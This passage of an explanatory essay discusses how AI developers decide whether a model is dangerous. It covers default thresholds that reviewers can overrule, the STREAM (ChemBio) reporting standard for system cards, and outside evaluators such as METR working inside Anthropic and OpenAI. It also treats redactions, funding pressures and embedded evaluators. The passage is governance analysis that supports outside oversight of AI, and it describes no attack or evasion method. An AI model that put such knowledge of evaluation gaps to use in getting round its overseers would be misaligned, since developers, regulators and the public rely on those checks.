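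These are good arguments against letting one score decide, but a developer should still say something beforehand about how it will decide. Judgement after the fact can also fail. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers from people about their own work. It also thought the overall argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

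A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a default that reviewers can overrule. Before the trial, M's team could write that it will treat M as dangerous if the upper end of the interval for U is above 2, unless the review group publishes its reasons for deciding otherwise. M's upper end was 5.0, so the default would be to treat M as dangerous. The review group could still overrule that, for instance if it discovered that participants in the trial's two groups had differed in training, but it would have to publish its reasons, so readers could see that the developer had made an exception.

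OpenAI's fixed levels on automated tests work a little like this, because exceeding one prompts a closer look. They would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI published each level before the test and, whenever a model exceeded one, explained why the company did or did not conclude that the model had reached the next tier.

### Checks from outside the company

Outsiders can first check what a company publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what a system card needs to contain. For each test, the developer should explain which part of a threat model it covers and what level of performance would cause concern. The card should also describe the questions, the scoring, the model version, its safeguards and the effort put into elicitation. Scores need a measure of uncertainty and a human baseline, or a reason for having none.

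The standard also covers how the developer gets from scores to a conclusion, including what evidence would have changed that conclusion and how long staff had to consider the results before the release. These items directly address the critics' complaint. A developer could meet the whole standard and still reach the wrong conclusion, but a specialist could see from the card where the reasoning went wrong.

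A system card is the company's own account, so the second kind of check is to give outside evaluators access to the company. The terms of access vary widely. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI, a total of 18 person-days. At Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, or about 138 person-days. METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews there and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The OpenAI investigators had the narrower job of reconstructing one incident, but they had far less time to follow up anything unexpected.

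Both companies could redact non-public information from the published reports, but the evaluators could disclose important redactions. At Anthropic, they could also state whether their findings depended on the redacted material. These disclosures stop a company from making a conclusion look better supported, or a report more complete, than it is, although readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

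Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. The second concern is a safety argument that also serves the company's interests. Letting a government institute or a second evaluator read the redacted evidence would address that concern without publishing anything.

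Money could also influence an evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and KSL reports that METR relies on donations. METR did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Access for evaluations probably matters more to an evaluator than payment or free use, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back.

Embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a developer for an extended period, could reduce that problem if the company can't easily end the arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to accept them as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from that promise but is a good example of why such evaluators are useful. Embedded evaluators can see a model before employees start using it and watch safeguards change from week to week,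 whereas an evaluator who visits before a launch sees only the finished product.

How useful evaluators are will depend partly on whether they can choose what to examine, speak to staff in private and publish an unfavourable conclusion. They also need to know what happens if they object to a release. An evaluator who cannot delay a release can still warn the board, a regulator or the public, but the company's executives decide whether to go ahead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November with proposed principles for legislation, that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. So far, that decision has mostly been left to developers.
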